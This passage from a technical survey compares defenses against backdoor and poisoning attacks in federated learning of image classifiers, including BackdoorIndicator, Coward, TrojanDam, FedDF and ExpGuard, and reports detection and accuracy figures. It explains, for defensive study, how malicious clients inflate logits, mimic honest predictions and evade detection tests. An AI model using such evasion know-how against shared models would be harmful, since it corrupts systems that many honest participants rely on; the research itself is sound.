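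When client data were more even and the attacker used a high learning rate, the method rejected 90% of malicious updates, but the remaining 10% were enough for an attack success rate of 56%. Li and Dai found that fast training by the attacker erases the indicator. When the attacker adapted to the test, detection fell to 53%, and limiting the length of updates raised it to 75%.

The source of the images had little effect on how many malicious updates were detected. In a shorter test, the method rejected 96% of malicious updates with CIFAR-100, 93% with the handwritten characters of EMNIST and 90% with random noise. It also rejected 22% of honest updates with CIFAR-100, 32% with EMNIST and 41% with noise. The number of images mattered mainly below 200. The server rejected 53% of honest updates with 100 images, 24% with 200 and 19% with 1,100.

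Even the 22% rejection rate for honest clients is high when attackers are rare. With one malicious client among ten, the server rejects about two honest clients for every malicious one. These rejections have little effect on the model's overall accuracy because other clients usually supply similar data. In every case, accuracy stayed within four points of training without a defense. The rejections could matter more to a client whose data nobody else has.

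### Why honest clients fail the test

*Coward* attributes these false alarms to OOD prediction bias, the tendency of a network to put unfamiliar inputs into a few favoured classes with high confidence. In the earlier example, the honest client's photographs are nearly all cats, and its model calls every unfamiliar image a cat. The model gets all of the roughly 80 images labelled "cat" right and the other 720 wrong. Its overall accuracy is 10%, no better than guessing, but the server rejects it because its highest accuracy for any one label is 100%.

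To check this, *Coward* ran the inspection on CIFAR-10 models with and without planting an indicator first. Some honest models approached or exceeded the 95% threshold for a class even when the server had planted nothing. Planting an indicator made the bias stronger and less stable, so the favoured class changed from round to round. *Coward* attributes this to the random labels, which can assign similar images to different classes.

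The malicious model also assigned unrelated images to the attacker's target class when there was no indicator to preserve. BackdoorIndicator may therefore work partly by detecting this collapse into one class rather than the survival of the indicator. That would help explain why random noise catches attackers almost as well as photographs do, and why honest models that collapse in the same way are so hard to tell apart from malicious ones.

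### Coward's inverted test

*Coward* relies on the opposite interaction, in which a later backdoor tends to suppress an earlier one that has a different target label. Backdoors with the same target label tend to coexist. The server can therefore plant a mark that only malicious clients should destroy.

The server starts with 1,000 out-of-distribution (OOD) images and maps each of their original classes to a fixed task class. It then adds its own trigger to 20% of the images and trains the model to put all of those in one chosen class, such as class 8, as a watermark. When a client returns a model, the server measures how often it still puts triggered images in class 8 and rejects the update if the rate is below 5%.

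A bias towards class 8 now helps an honest client pass. A bias towards another class could still hurt its chances, but in the paper's examples, triggered images were mostly classified as class 8 even when the same images without the trigger were not. The threshold is also lenient enough that an honest model can lose most of the watermark and still pass.

The table compares the percentage of honest updates that each method rejected on CIFAR-10. The first column of figures comes from Li and Dai, and the other two come from *Coward*, which used more evenly distributed client data.

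| Source of OOD images | BackdoorIndicator, first study | BackdoorIndicator, second study | Coward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 22.4 | 14.2 | 6.7 |
| EMNIST | 32.3 | 24.0 | 7.3 |
| Random noise | 41.3 | 57.4 | 12.7 |

Both studies find that BackdoorIndicator rejects more honest updates when the public images look less like the task's photographs. *Coward* presents this as a general rule, but visual similarity is again an unreliable guide in its own results. On the CIFAR-100 task, BackdoorIndicator rejected 34% of honest updates when it used EMNIST characters and 45% when it used CIFAR-10 photographs.

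Coward's advantage was larger on the other tasks. Across three degrees of unevenness, it rejected 3% to 9% of honest updates on CIFAR-100 and 2% to 8% on EMNIST, while BackdoorIndicator rejected 44% to 58%. Coward also caught at least 98% of malicious updates in these tests. But fewer false alarms did not make the model more accurate. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 90.5% with Coward and 91.4% with BackdoorIndicator. Reducing false alarms mainly benefits the honest clients that would otherwise lose their influence on the model.

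The main results look somewhat better than a server should expect, for two reasons. First, the researchers used class 8 for the watermark in all of them. When they tried all nine classes other than the attacker's, class 8 had the lowest false-alarm rate, at 4.0%, and class 9 had the highest, at 17.8%. Second, they never gave the watermark and the attack the same target. They say that backdoors with the same target coexist, so such an attack might go undetected. Changing the watermark class from time to time would reduce that risk, but the server would sometimes use a class with more false alarms.

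### Hardening the model instead of rejecting clients

Detection has to work in nearly every round, because the effects of a few missed updates can accumulate. Dai and colleagues, including both designers of BackdoorIndicator, found that an attack early in training could reach a 40% success rate before that method's detection became reliable. Their alternative, TrojanDam, accepts every update and tries to leave less room in the model for a backdoor.

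The idea depends on where backdoors are stored. Honest updates make most of their changes in a small share of a model's parameters and barely touch the rest. A backdoor in the neglected parameters meets little opposition when the server averages the updates. TrojanDam gives those parameters something else to learn in every round:

1. The server takes 800 OOD images, adds fresh noise and assigns fresh random labels. This is the flood set.
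2. It takes another 300 OOD images and labels them with the current model's own predictions. This shadow set stands in for the task data that the server lacks.
3. It computes gradients on both sets together and on the shadow set alone. Where these differ most, the parameters respond to unfamiliar inputs but matter little to the task.
4. It trains about 15% of the parameters, chosen by this difference, on both sets and sends the model to the clients.
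5. It shortens unusually long client updates and averages them all.

The shadow set uses the overconfidence that causes trouble for BackdoorIndicator. If a model confidently classifies a CIFAR-100 image as a ship, its internal features for that image are often close to those for real ships. The image can then substitute for a ship in training, even though it shows something else.

In the twelve attacks described above, the attack success rate averaged 12% with TrojanDam, compared with 27% for BackdoorIndicator and 72% for FLTrust. Two further attacks optimised the trigger itself. TrojanDam limited their success rates to 31% and 36%, but these attacks lasted only 100 rounds, so the rates might have continued to rise. BackdoorIndicator did nearly as well against the first, with a success rate of 42%, but failed against the second, which succeeded 97% of the time.

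The choice of public data matters far more here than for detection. One attack's success rate was 23% with a flood set from CIFAR-100, 56% with pure noise and 65% with EMNIST, all with the same shadow set. Without TrojanDam, it was 79%. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to visual variety, since EMNIST's characters consist of little more than foreground and background. Huang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why photographs worked better than digits in their entropy test. EMNIST did worse than noise, which suggests that a real dataset is not always better than an artificial one.

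More flood images protect the model for longer but reduce its accuracy. With 200 images, the attack success rate reached 35% by round 588, and with 800 it took until round 2,104. Accuracy on ordinary images was 89.0% with 200 flood images and 86.7% with 800, compared with 90.2% when there was no attack. The lower accuracy affects every client, but no honest client's update is excluded. TrojanDam also assumes that malicious clients make up at most half of each round, which BackdoorIndicator and Coward do not.

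### Looking for the backdoor's shortcut

AGSD, the method of Ali and colleagues, needs only about 50 images and plants nothing in the model. It uses adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to make a model misclassify an image. A backdoor gives the model a shortcut from almost any image to the target class, and computing a perturbation tends to exploit that shortcut. Perturbed images therefore push a backdoored model towards one class with high confidence, while a model without a backdoor makes more varied mistakes. AGSD treats high confidence as a warning sign, whereas Huang and colleagues' entropy test counts it in a client's favour.

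In each round, the server rescales the updates, averages them into a provisional model and sorts the clients into two groups. It then perturbs its images to make the provisional model wrong and, as far as possible, wrong in the same way every time. Each client's model classifies the perturbed images. If σᵢ measures the spread of client i's predictions over the classes and ηᵢ its confidence, the trust index is

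γᵢ = softmax(σ)ᵢ − k · softmax(η)ᵢ

where softmax turns the clients' values into positive shares that add up to 1. The server chooses the group with the higher average trust index, whichever group is larger, and leaves out any client in it with a poor record from earlier rounds. The weight k is supposed to rise when the spreads are too similar to separate the clients. The published formula sets k = e⁻ᵂ, with W = (maximum − minimum) / (mean − minimum) over the spreads' softmax shares. Since the maximum is never below the mean, W is at least 1, and k cannot exceed 0.37 however similar the spreads are. Confidence therefore always counts for less than spread.

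Choosing a group by trust instead of size matters because clients join at random, so attackers can be the majority in a round. In the main tests, 45 of 100 clients were malicious and ten took part in each round, so attackers outnumbered honest clients in about a quarter of the rounds.

Ali and colleagues also tested the same defense with matched and with foreign data, a comparison missing from most studies of labelled proxies. For GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes, the foreign data were CIFAR-10 photographs in ten unrelated classes. Across four attacks, the attack success rate was between 0% and 8% with matched images and between 0% and 2% with the photographs, and the accuracies were within two points of each other. Foreign data also did as well as matched data when the task was CIFAR-10 or MNIST.

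The equality no longer held when clients' data became uneven. The table gives results for traffic signs under one attack. A higher skew means a larger share of each class belongs to one group of clients.

| Clients' data | Matched images: accuracy | Matched: attack success | Foreign images: accuracy | Foreign: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew 0.3 | 89% | 0% | 88% | 3% |
| Skew 0.5 | 87% | 0% | 37% | 0% |
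| Skew 0.7 | 9% | 2% | 54% | 45% |
| Another form of unevenness | 89% | 0% | 86% | 22% |

At a skew of 0.7, training failed even with matched images, while plain averaging reached 91% accuracy and a 99% attack success rate. Ali and colleagues describe training here as highly unstable, so the individual figures deserve little weight. Still, in two settings where matched images worked, foreign images did clearly worse, which was unexpected given the tests with similar clients.

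### Which gaps still matter

A label-space gap does no harm in these methods, and BackdoorIndicator and TrojanDam require one because they use images that belong to none of the task's classes. A class-mix gap also matters little to them, since the server assigns the labels itself. In most of the tests, a domain gap did not make attackers harder to catch, but it can increase false alarms in BackdoorIndicator. Images with too little variety can make TrojanDam nearly useless.

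Unrelated data introduces a new weakness because the server judges clients by behaviour their training was never meant to control. An honest client's model learns to recognise cats or traffic signs from its own data, and its response to an unrelated image is a side effect of that training. The more unusual the client's data, the harder that side effect is to predict. Matched images avoid part of this problem, but a server that has them still needs a test for backdoors.

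Li and Dai argue that one automated evasion method cannot defeat BackdoorIndicator because the attacker doesn't know the indicator images. If those images come from a public proxy dataset, the attacker may know the dataset, in which case only the selection of images and their random labels remain secret. Attackers can also use out-of-distribution data of their own.

These tests also cannot replace a defense against untargeted attacks. A client that replaces its model with noise destroys the indicator, and BackdoorIndicator would probably accept the update because it treats a lost indicator as a sign of honest training. Coward would probably reject the same model because it lost the watermark. A server using BackdoorIndicator would need a second check, such as the loss on labelled data or the entropy of predictions, to catch clients that break the model.

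## Distillation through public data and its resistance to malicious clients

Scoring and testing use public data to judge what clients send, while distillation uses it to build the model. Some or all of what the clients have learned reaches the model through their predictions on public inputs. Some forms of distillation limit how much damage a malicious client can do, but the two best-known methods, FedMD and FedDF, do not.

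### FedMD: averaging class scores

Li and Wang designed FedMD for organisations, such as hospitals, that want to learn together but each use a model of their own design. A server can't average the parameters of differently built models, but it can average their logits, the raw class scores that a model computes before turning them into probabilities. Training works as follows:

1. Each client trains its model on a labelled public dataset until it stops improving, and then on its own small private dataset.
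2. The server picks 5,000 public inputs at random, and each client uploads its logits for them.
3. The server averages the logits into a consensus and sends it back.
4. Each client trains its model to approach the consensus on those inputs.
5. Each client trains for a few more passes on its private data, and the process repeats from step 2.

The experiments used ten clients, each with a different network. In one task, clients classified handwritten letters, with MNIST digits as the public data. In the other, they classified images from classes in CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the public data. In the easier version of each task, a client had three private examples per class. In the harder version, clients had to generalise beyond their own data. For example, a client whose only examples of large carnivores were wolves also had to classify lions as large carnivores.

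Exchanging logits raised test accuracy by about 20% on average. The comparison models had already trained on the public data and on their own private data, so extra images alone can't explain the gain. Most models ended within a few percentage points of the accuracy they would have reached by training on everyone's pooled private data.

In *Training Heterogeneous Client Models using Knowledge Distillation in Serverless Federated Learning*, Chadha, Khera and colleagues (2024) recommend public data with few classes and many examples, because each model has to cover the public classes as well as the private ones. In their tests with 100 clients, FedDF worked better than FedMD on extremely uneven data and was also faster and cheaper.

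FedMD's consensus is also easy to degrade. Li and Wang found that even when all clients were honest, much weaker models tended to lower everyone's accuracy if they counted equally, and that giving those models less weight helped.

### FedDF: matching the clients' average prediction

In FedDF, clients upload their models as in ordinary federated learning, and the server does the distillation. It first averages the clients' parameters to get a merged model. It then runs all the client models on batches of unlabelled public inputs and trains the merged model to match their average logits. For a public input x and K clients, the loss is

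KL( σ( (1/K) Σₖ f(wₖ, x) ) ‖ σ( f(w, x) ) )

where f(wₖ, x) stands for the logits of client k's model, w for the merged model's parameters and σ for the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. KL is the same divergence that Pan and colleagues used to compare two datasets, but here it compares two predictions. If the clients' average gives an image the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the merged model gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the loss is

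0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.09

Distillation doesn't use the true class of the public image, so it can use images from outside the task's classes, for which loss scoring is impossible. Suppose the three classes are cat, dog and ship, and the public image shows a leopard. If the clients' models together assign 70% probability to "cat", the merged model can learn to respond to fur and whiskers as the clients' models do.

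Lin and colleagues tested FedDF with CIFAR-100 as the public data for CIFAR-10, and with downsampled ImageNet images as the public data for CIFAR-100. Eight of the 20 clients took part in each of 100 rounds. The table gives accuracy in percent. The FedAvg figures come from a version of the network that suits FedAvg better than the one used for FedDF.

| Task | Public data | Skew parameter | FedAvg | FedDF |
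|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 1 | 78.6 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 1 | 42.5 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 0.1 | 36.7 | 39.3 |

FedDF leads by two to five points in final accuracy and by much more in speed. On CIFAR-10 with a skew parameter of 0.1, it took 39 rounds to reach 75% accuracy, while FedAvg took 325.

Much of the merged model's accuracy comes from starting with the parameter average. When the server instead started from the previous round's model, which could then learn from the clients only through the public images, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 74.1% at a skew of 1 and from 71.8% to 62.9% at 0.1. FedAvg reached 62.4% at 0.1 with the same network. With very uneven clients, distillation alone was hardly better than averaging, and the benefit came from combining the two.

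In these experiments, the server also had labeled data from the task itself, in addition to a proxy. It held back 10% of the CIFAR training images and used them to decide when to stop distilling. A server with such data could score clients directly. In the text experiments, the "public" data were half of the task's own training set, so those experiments did not test a proxy.

### Changing the public data

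In Lin and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, the source of the distillation data mattered little as long as the images were realistic. Photographs from CIFAR, ImageNet and STL-10 gave similar results, as did artificial images from a pretrained generator, but random noise caused an abrupt drop in accuracy.

A further experiment used only ImageNet classes that had no counterpart in CIFAR-100. The number of classes made little difference, although accuracy was highest when the public data had about as many classes as the task. One percent of the images, about half as many as a single client held, was enough for reasonably good results. A hundred training steps per round were also enough, which suggests that a server without labelled data could stop training after a fixed number of steps.

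The merged model lost some accuracy when the task had far more classes than the public data. With STL-10 as the public data for ImageNet, it was about six points less accurate than the clients' averaged predictions, whereas on CIFAR-10 the difference was negligible.

*FEDAUX* (Sattler, Korjakow and colleagues, 2021) later tested FedDF on CIFAR-10 with eight public datasets and found even less sensitivity to the choice of public dataset. When clients had similar data, accuracy ranged only from 79.3% to 80.9%. SVHN house numbers gave the highest accuracy, and STL-10, which resembles CIFAR-10 much more closely, gave the lowest.

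This may be partly because distillation changed the merged model very little. The server made only one pass over the public data per round, with small steps, and in a similar experiment FedDF reached 81.4% while plain FedAvg reached 82.2%. If the merged model stays close to the parameter average, the choice of public images can hardly matter. These results therefore show that unsuitable images do little harm in FedDF, but they are weak evidence that such images can carry much information.

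### A bound that leaves out the public data

Lin and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of the ensemble, the classifier that averages the clients' predictions. For K clients with m examples each, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

L(ensemble) ≤ L̂(pooled) + (1/K) Σₖ [½ d(Dₖ, D) + λₖ] + K(4 + √log τ(2m)) / (δ√(2m))

L(ensemble) is the expected error on the clients' combined distribution D, and L̂(pooled) is the training error of a model fitted to all the clients' data together. Dₖ is the distribution of client k's data, λₖ is the lowest total error any one model could have on Dₖ and D, and τ measures how flexible the models are.

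Any pair of models has a rate of disagreement on P and one on Q. The domain discrepancy d(P, Q) is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs. If some pair disagrees on 5% of P and 25% of Q, the discrepancy is at least 0.4.

In the bound, this term compares each client with the clients' combined data, so it grows as clients become less alike. The public data don't appear anywhere, because the bound covers only the ensemble and not the model that learns from it. Lin and colleagues say that the gap between the public and task data determines how well knowledge transfers, but they give no formula for this. The definition of d supplies one if the class of models includes both the ensemble and the merged model. Writing P for the public distribution,

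L(merged) ≤ L(ensemble) + disagreement on P + ½ d(P, D)

If the merged model is wrong on an example that the ensemble gets right, the two must disagree on that example, and d limits how much their rate of disagreement can change between P and D. Suppose the ensemble is wrong on 15% of the task data, the merged model disagrees with it on 3% of the public data, and ½ d is 0.05. The merged model is then wrong on at most 15% + 3% + 5% = 23% of the task data. For large networks, however, ½ d may be close to its maximum of 1, because two such networks could probably agree on nearly all house numbers and disagree on nearly all animals.

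The original bound has a similar problem. With 20 clients, 2,250 images each and 95% confidence, its last term is at least 24, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Each client would need about 1.3 million images to bring that term below 1, so the support for FedDF comes from its experiments.

### FedAUX: weighting clients by input

FedDF gives every client the same weight on every public input. This is a poor choice when one client has only cats and another only ships, because each model will still make a prediction about images it has no basis for judging. FedAUX, the method of Sattler and colleagues, gives a client more weight on public inputs that resemble its own data:

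1. The server trains a feature extractor on the public data without using labels and sends it to the clients as a starting point.
2. Each client trains a small classifier to tell its own data from a sample of the public data.
3. For every remaining public input x, this classifier produces a score sᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, which is high if x looks like client i's data.
4. The server distils the weighted average σ( Σ sᵢ(x) fᵢ(x) / Σ sᵢ(x) ), where fᵢ(x) stands for client i's logits.

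The clients add random noise to the scoring classifier because a high score on a public image reveals that the client holds similar images.

Suppose the public image shows a lion. The cat client gives "cat" and "ship" logits of 4 and 0, and the ship client gives them 0 and 6. The equal average is (2, 3), which gives "ship" a probability of 73%. Weighting the cat client by 0.9 and the ship client by 0.1 changes the average to (3.6, 0.6), which gives "cat" a probability of 95%.

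The benefit is largest when clients differ most. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40 clients, each with nearly all of its data from one class. The middle column shows results for FedDF with pretraining on the public data added, still with equal weights.

| Public data | FedDF | FedDF with pretraining | FedAUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 27.9 | 43.0 | 76.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.5 | 41.6 | 71.5 |
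| ImageNet dogs | 28.9 | 41.1 | 71.8 |
| ImageNet devices | 26.3 | 35.9 | 71.5 |
| SVHN house numbers | 28.1 | 29.6 | 43.7 |

Photographs of devices worked as well as photographs of dogs, although CIFAR-10 includes dogs. House numbers did far worse, probably because they look so unlike any client's photographs that all the scores are low and do little to show which client to trust. When clients had similar data, the weighting added almost nothing (88.5% against 88.3% on STL-10).

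### When predictions are the only channel

Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, studied a simpler method in which clients send the server only class probabilities on unlabelled public inputs. The server averages these probabilities, trains a model on them and sends that model to the clients for the next round. It trains a fresh model each round because inaccurate predictions in early rounds otherwise did lasting damage.

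For CIFAR-10, they used the 100,000 unlabelled photographs in STL-10 as the public data and reached 87.7% accuracy. For CIFAR-100, they tried shrunken ImageNet photographs and an extended CIFAR-100 collection of 30,000 images. Neither gave good accuracy, which they attribute to domain drift, so they used CIFAR-100's own training images as both private and public data.

FedDF had improved on FedAvg with shrunken ImageNet photographs on the same task. The two studies had different standards, since FedDF's best result on CIFAR-100 was 47% with a small network, while Roux and colleagues reached 67% with a larger one and the task's own images. Parameter averaging probably also explains part of the difference, because FedDF starts each round with an average of the clients' models, which already contains much of what they have learned. A server that starts afresh has to learn everything from the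 clients' responses to public inputs. If those responses never distinguish oaks from maples, the server can't learn the distinction, however many images it has. FedDF also failed on random noise, which is the extreme case of this problem.

### What a malicious client can change

The word "robust" in the title of the FedDF paper refers to differences in clients' data and model designs, not to attacks. Lin and colleagues did not test malicious clients. Their only protection is to drop models that guess at random on the held-out labelled data. This step was necessary even with honest clients. On a network without normalisation layers, FedAvg reached 7.5% accuracy without it and 78.3% with it. A malicious client could pass the check by submitting a model that does somewhat better than random guessing.

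A malicious client can damage FedDF in two ways. It can inflate its parameters to control the average that the server starts from, just as in FedAvg. It can also inflate its logits, which have no upper limit. Suppose 19 honest clients give the correct class a logit of 5 and a wrong class 0, while one malicious client gives them 0 and 200. The averages are 4.75 and 10, so the distilled target puts more than 99% on the wrong class. FedMD has the same weakness because it also averages logits. In FedAUX, a malicious client could claim a score of 1 on every input. If nine honest clients each have a score of 0.1 on an image, the malicious client gets 53% of the weight, even before it inflates its logits.

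Averaging probabilities instead of logits, and leaving out the parameters, closes these routes. Let β be the malicious share of the clients, and let h and b be the honest and malicious clients' average probabilities for one public input. The server's target is

(1 − β)h + βb

The Euclidean distance between two lists of probabilities is at most √2, so if a fraction β of clients is malicious, they can move the target by at most β√2. This limit is 0.07 when one client in 20 is malicious and 0.64 when nine in 20 are. Roux and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the training gradient is at most proportional to β, although the constant depends on the model and the data and could be large.

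A malicious minority can still change which class comes first. If the honest clients favour the right class over some wrong class by a margin g, malicious clients who put all their probability on the wrong class will win when

g < β / (1 − β)

Suppose the honest average is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the attackers choose the third class, so the margin g is 0.6. With 20% malicious clients, the target is (0.56, 0.16, 0.28), and the first class still leads. With 45%, the target is (0.39, 0.11, 0.51), and the third class leads. Attackers with a 45% share can change the leading class on every input where the margin is below 0.82. A single malicious client among 20 can do so only where the margin is below 0.05.

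### Cronus: filtering predictions one input at a time

*Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) earlier proposed replacing the average of the predictions with a robust estimate. Each client trains alone, then uploads its class probabilities for unlabelled public inputs. For each input, the server finds the direction in which the clients' predictions vary most, removes the most extreme predictions along it, repeats this once and averages the rest. The clients then train on their private data and the public inputs, using the server's averages as labels for the public inputs.

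This type of filter works best on short lists of numbers. A prediction for CIFAR-10 has ten numbers, while a network can have millions of parameters. According to the theory behind Cronus, filtering parameters would require at least 100,000 times as many clients to give the same guarantee. Small distortions can also add up over many parameters without making an update look unusual, but they can add up much less over ten probabilities.

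The table compares accuracy without an attack and under the most damaging attack tested against each rule, with just under half the clients malicious.

| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | Cronus, no attack | Cronus, attacked | Median, attacked | Krum, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.9 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 14.5 | 16.2 |
| MNIST | 96.7 | 95.2 | 93.7 | 91.5 | 89.9 |
| Purchase | 93.3 | 89.6 | 88.0 | 12.5 | 49.6 |
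| CIFAR-10 | 88.4 | 80.1 | 78.0 | 15.1 | 18.0 |

Attacks lower Cronus's accuracy by about two points at most, but even without an attack, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is eight points below FedAvg's. Clients still gain from taking part, since a CIFAR-10 model trained alone reached only 66.8%. Bulyan, a stricter rule that also filters parameters, kept 75.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, but only four of the 20 clients were malicious.

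Cronus also reveals less about private data than FedAvg does. An attack to determine whether a particular shopping record was in a client's training set succeeded 77% of the time with FedAvg and 55% with Cronus. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

These results are limited evidence about proxies, because each task's public data apparently came from the same dataset as the clients' data. The attacks were also mild for this setting. Apart from label flipping, Chang and colleagues used attacks designed for parameters.

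### Attacks designed for predictions

Roux and colleagues first compared parameter averaging and distillation, both without defenses, on CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10. Parameter averaging collapsed when two of 20 clients uploaded random noise. Distillation's accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 76.9% when nine of 20 clients agreed on a random label for each public input. The attacks were different and both were crude, so the result mainly confirms that clients can do less damage with crude attacks when they send predictions instead of parameters.

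They then developed two stronger attacks. In the first, malicious clients put all their probability on the class the honest clients consider least likely. In the second, they choose the class least similar to the honest clients' answer. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with nine of 20 clients malicious and STL-10 as the public data. Without an attack, accuracy was 87.7%. The "hidden" versions and ExpGuard are explained below.

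| Attack | Averaging | Geometric median | Cronus filter | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 84.6 | 85.4 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| Least likely class | 73.4 | 83.3 | 80.6 | 85.4 |
| Least similar class | 68.4 | 78.4 | 74.5 | 85.5 |
| Least likely class, hidden | not reported | 78.0 | 78.5 | 83.8 |
| Least similar class, hidden | not reported | 79.4 | 77.3 | 83.2 |

Cronus's filter lost up to 13 points here, so it was almost unaffected in the original tests partly because those attacks were weak. On CINIC-10, the least-similar-class attack lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 45.9% with averaging and to 65.9% with the Cronus filter. These figures are close to a worst case, because the attackers saw every honest prediction before sending their own and took the class similarities from a fully trained model.

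Cronus judges each public input separately, so a client that gives an extreme answer on one image is not penalized for it on the next. ExpGuard, the defense that Roux and colleagues propose, instead gives client i an outlier score σᵢ based on its predictions for the whole public set and multiplies the client's weight by e^(−σᵢ) in every round. If an honest client scores 0.2 per round and a malicious one 0.8, the malicious client's weight after ten rounds is 0.25% of the honest client's. The version in the table scores each client by how extreme its predictions are along the direction in which predictions vary most.

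The choice of outlier score is critical. The paper states that ExpGuard improves every aggregation rule, but its results for the other versions show little or no benefit on CINIC-10. On CIFAR-10, combining ExpGuard with the Cronus filter lowered accuracy under the least-similar-class attack from 74.5% to 2.3%, far below random guessing. The 2.3% may be an error, since another column in the same table contains copied numbers. But a drop like this would also be expected if the server mistook attackers for honest clients early on and then gave them more weight every round.

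In the hidden attacks, malicious clients avoid standing out by copying whichever honest prediction does the most harm for each public input, much like the "mimic" attack on parameters. ExpGuard still kept accuracy above 83% on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the least-similar-class version of the attack reduced its accuracy from 66.8% to 46.4%. Plain averaging did slightly better than ExpGuard overall against hidden attacks. A server that can't predict the attack is still better off with ExpGuard, because its worst results are much less severe than those of averaging.

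All of these tests gave clients similar data. A client with unusual data would probably receive high outlier scores on much of the public set, and ExpGuard would reduce its influence a little more each round.

Other researchers have also attacked logits directly. Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024), in *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, argue that attacks built for parameters are inefficient in distillation-based learning. They propose an attack that rearranges the logits clients share on a public dataset, and a method for detecting it. *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (2024) alters logits so that the trained model makes confident mistakes. *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (2024) refines that attack by steering models towards plausible wrong answers. The refined attack reduced accuracy further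 on CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and SVHN.

### The public data under attack

Neither Chang and colleagues nor Roux and colleagues compared different public datasets on the same task under attack, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so, though one may exist. The CIFAR-10 experiments with STL-10 as the public data come closest to testing a public proxy. ExpGuard's worst result there was 4.5 points below the accuracy without an attack, compared with 7.3 points on CINIC-10, where the public data came from the same collection. The outside dataset didn't make the defense fail, but the tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that a proxy is harmless.

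There is still reason to expect a poor proxy to help attackers. They need the fewest clients on inputs where the honest clients' margin is small, and honest clients are likely to be less certain, or disagree more, about unfamiliar images. A prediction that gives one class 70% and spreads the rest evenly over nine others has a margin of 0.67. Its entropy is 1.27, within the range Huang and colleagues measured for honest CIFAR-10 models on Tiny-ImageNet. If all honest clients gave that prediction, attackers would need just over 40% of the clients to change the leading class. If disagreement among honest clients cut the margin to 0.2, they would need only 17%. The steep losses on CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes, fit this pattern even though the public images there matched perfectly.

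The same arithmetic suggests that the server could guard against malicious clients by ignoring public inputs where the leading class is ahead by β or less, where β is the largest share of clients that could be malicious. These clients can never give a wrong class a lead of more than β over the honest clients' first choice, so that first choice still leads on every input the server keeps. With 20% malicious clients, the server keeps every input with an honest margin above 0.5, but with a third or more, attackers could make it discard every input. The rule is untested, and it would discard the inputs on which honest clients are least certain, from which the merged model might have learned the most.

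## Medicine and keyboard text, where close public data is scarce

Most experiments described so far used digits and small photographs, for which free substitutes are easy to find. Medicine is a common example of a harder case. Huang and colleagues cited it to motivate their entropy test but did not measure how well public medical data would work. McMahan and colleagues made a similar argument about typed messages.

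A public X-ray may look much like a hospital's own, but checking its label takes medical training. Keyboard models learn to predict the next word, so any text supplies its own labels and can serve as a labelled proxy. The difficulty is finding text that resembles what people type.

### Public medical data and a particular group of hospitals

The operator of a server for a common medical task, such as finding pneumonia on X-rays, can probably obtain public labelled examples, but is less likely to find ones that match data from the hospitals in the federation. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Stanford University have released large sets of chest X-rays. The Camelyon17 collection contains lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals, and MIMIC contains intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston.

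Close public data is scarce in medicine partly because X-ray machines differ in contrast and resolution and laboratories stain tissue in different shades, which creates a domain gap. Patients also differ. A research hospital may see more advanced disease than a local clinic, so its data can differ in how common a condition is and how it looks.

Labels with the same name may also mean different things. Software extracted the NIH X-ray labels from radiologists' written reports, whereas a hospital in the federation might use the final diagnosis. This is a milder form of the problem that ruined the test with Japanese characters, and it can get worse as training continues.

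For example, suppose that a hospital and the public set agree on the labels of 80 clear images out of 100, but the hospital labels the other 20, which are faint, as pneumonia and the public set labels them as healthy. Suppose also that clear and faint images affect separate parts of the model, and that each image's effect is proportional to 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives to the image's label.

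- Early in training, the model gives every label a probability of 0.5. The server's update is (40, −10) and the hospital's is (40, 10), so their cosine is 0.88.
- Later, the model gives the right label 0.95 on clear images but is still undecided on faint ones. The updates are now (4, −10) and (4, 10), and the cosine is −0.72.

FLTrust would trust this honest hospital at first and reject it later, because only the disputed images still have much to teach the model.

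Rare conditions are a problem even with perfectly matched data. If one patient in 100 has a condition, a random set of 100 root examples has a 37% chance of containing no cases. A hospital that specialises in the condition would then send updates about a class that the server's data doesn't cover. The server could add public cases, but this would make the condition too common in its data unless the server gave those cases less weight.

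Access terms can also rule out a dataset. To use MIMIC, researchers must complete a training course and sign an agreement that restricts sharing, which may not suit a server run by several organisations. These restrictions also help a defense, because the server's data is harder for an attacker to obtain than an open dataset.

### What lost accuracy between hospitals says about a defense

Good evidence shows that models lose accuracy when used at hospitals they weren't trained on. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues reported that pneumonia classifiers often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data. The networks could also identify which hospital an image came from, and because pneumonia was much more common at one of the hospitals, a network could use signs of the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. A benchmark version of Camelyon17 tests models on slides from a hospital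 that was absent from training, and models usually lose accuracy there too.

This is only indirect evidence about a defense. Losses weaken the defense only when they differ between clients, because an equal loss for every client would leave their ranking unchanged. Suppose one honest hospital uses the same scanner as the public set and loses two points, while another uses an unusual scanner and loses 20. An attacker with the common scanner could make its model eight points worse than the first hospital's and still rank above the second.

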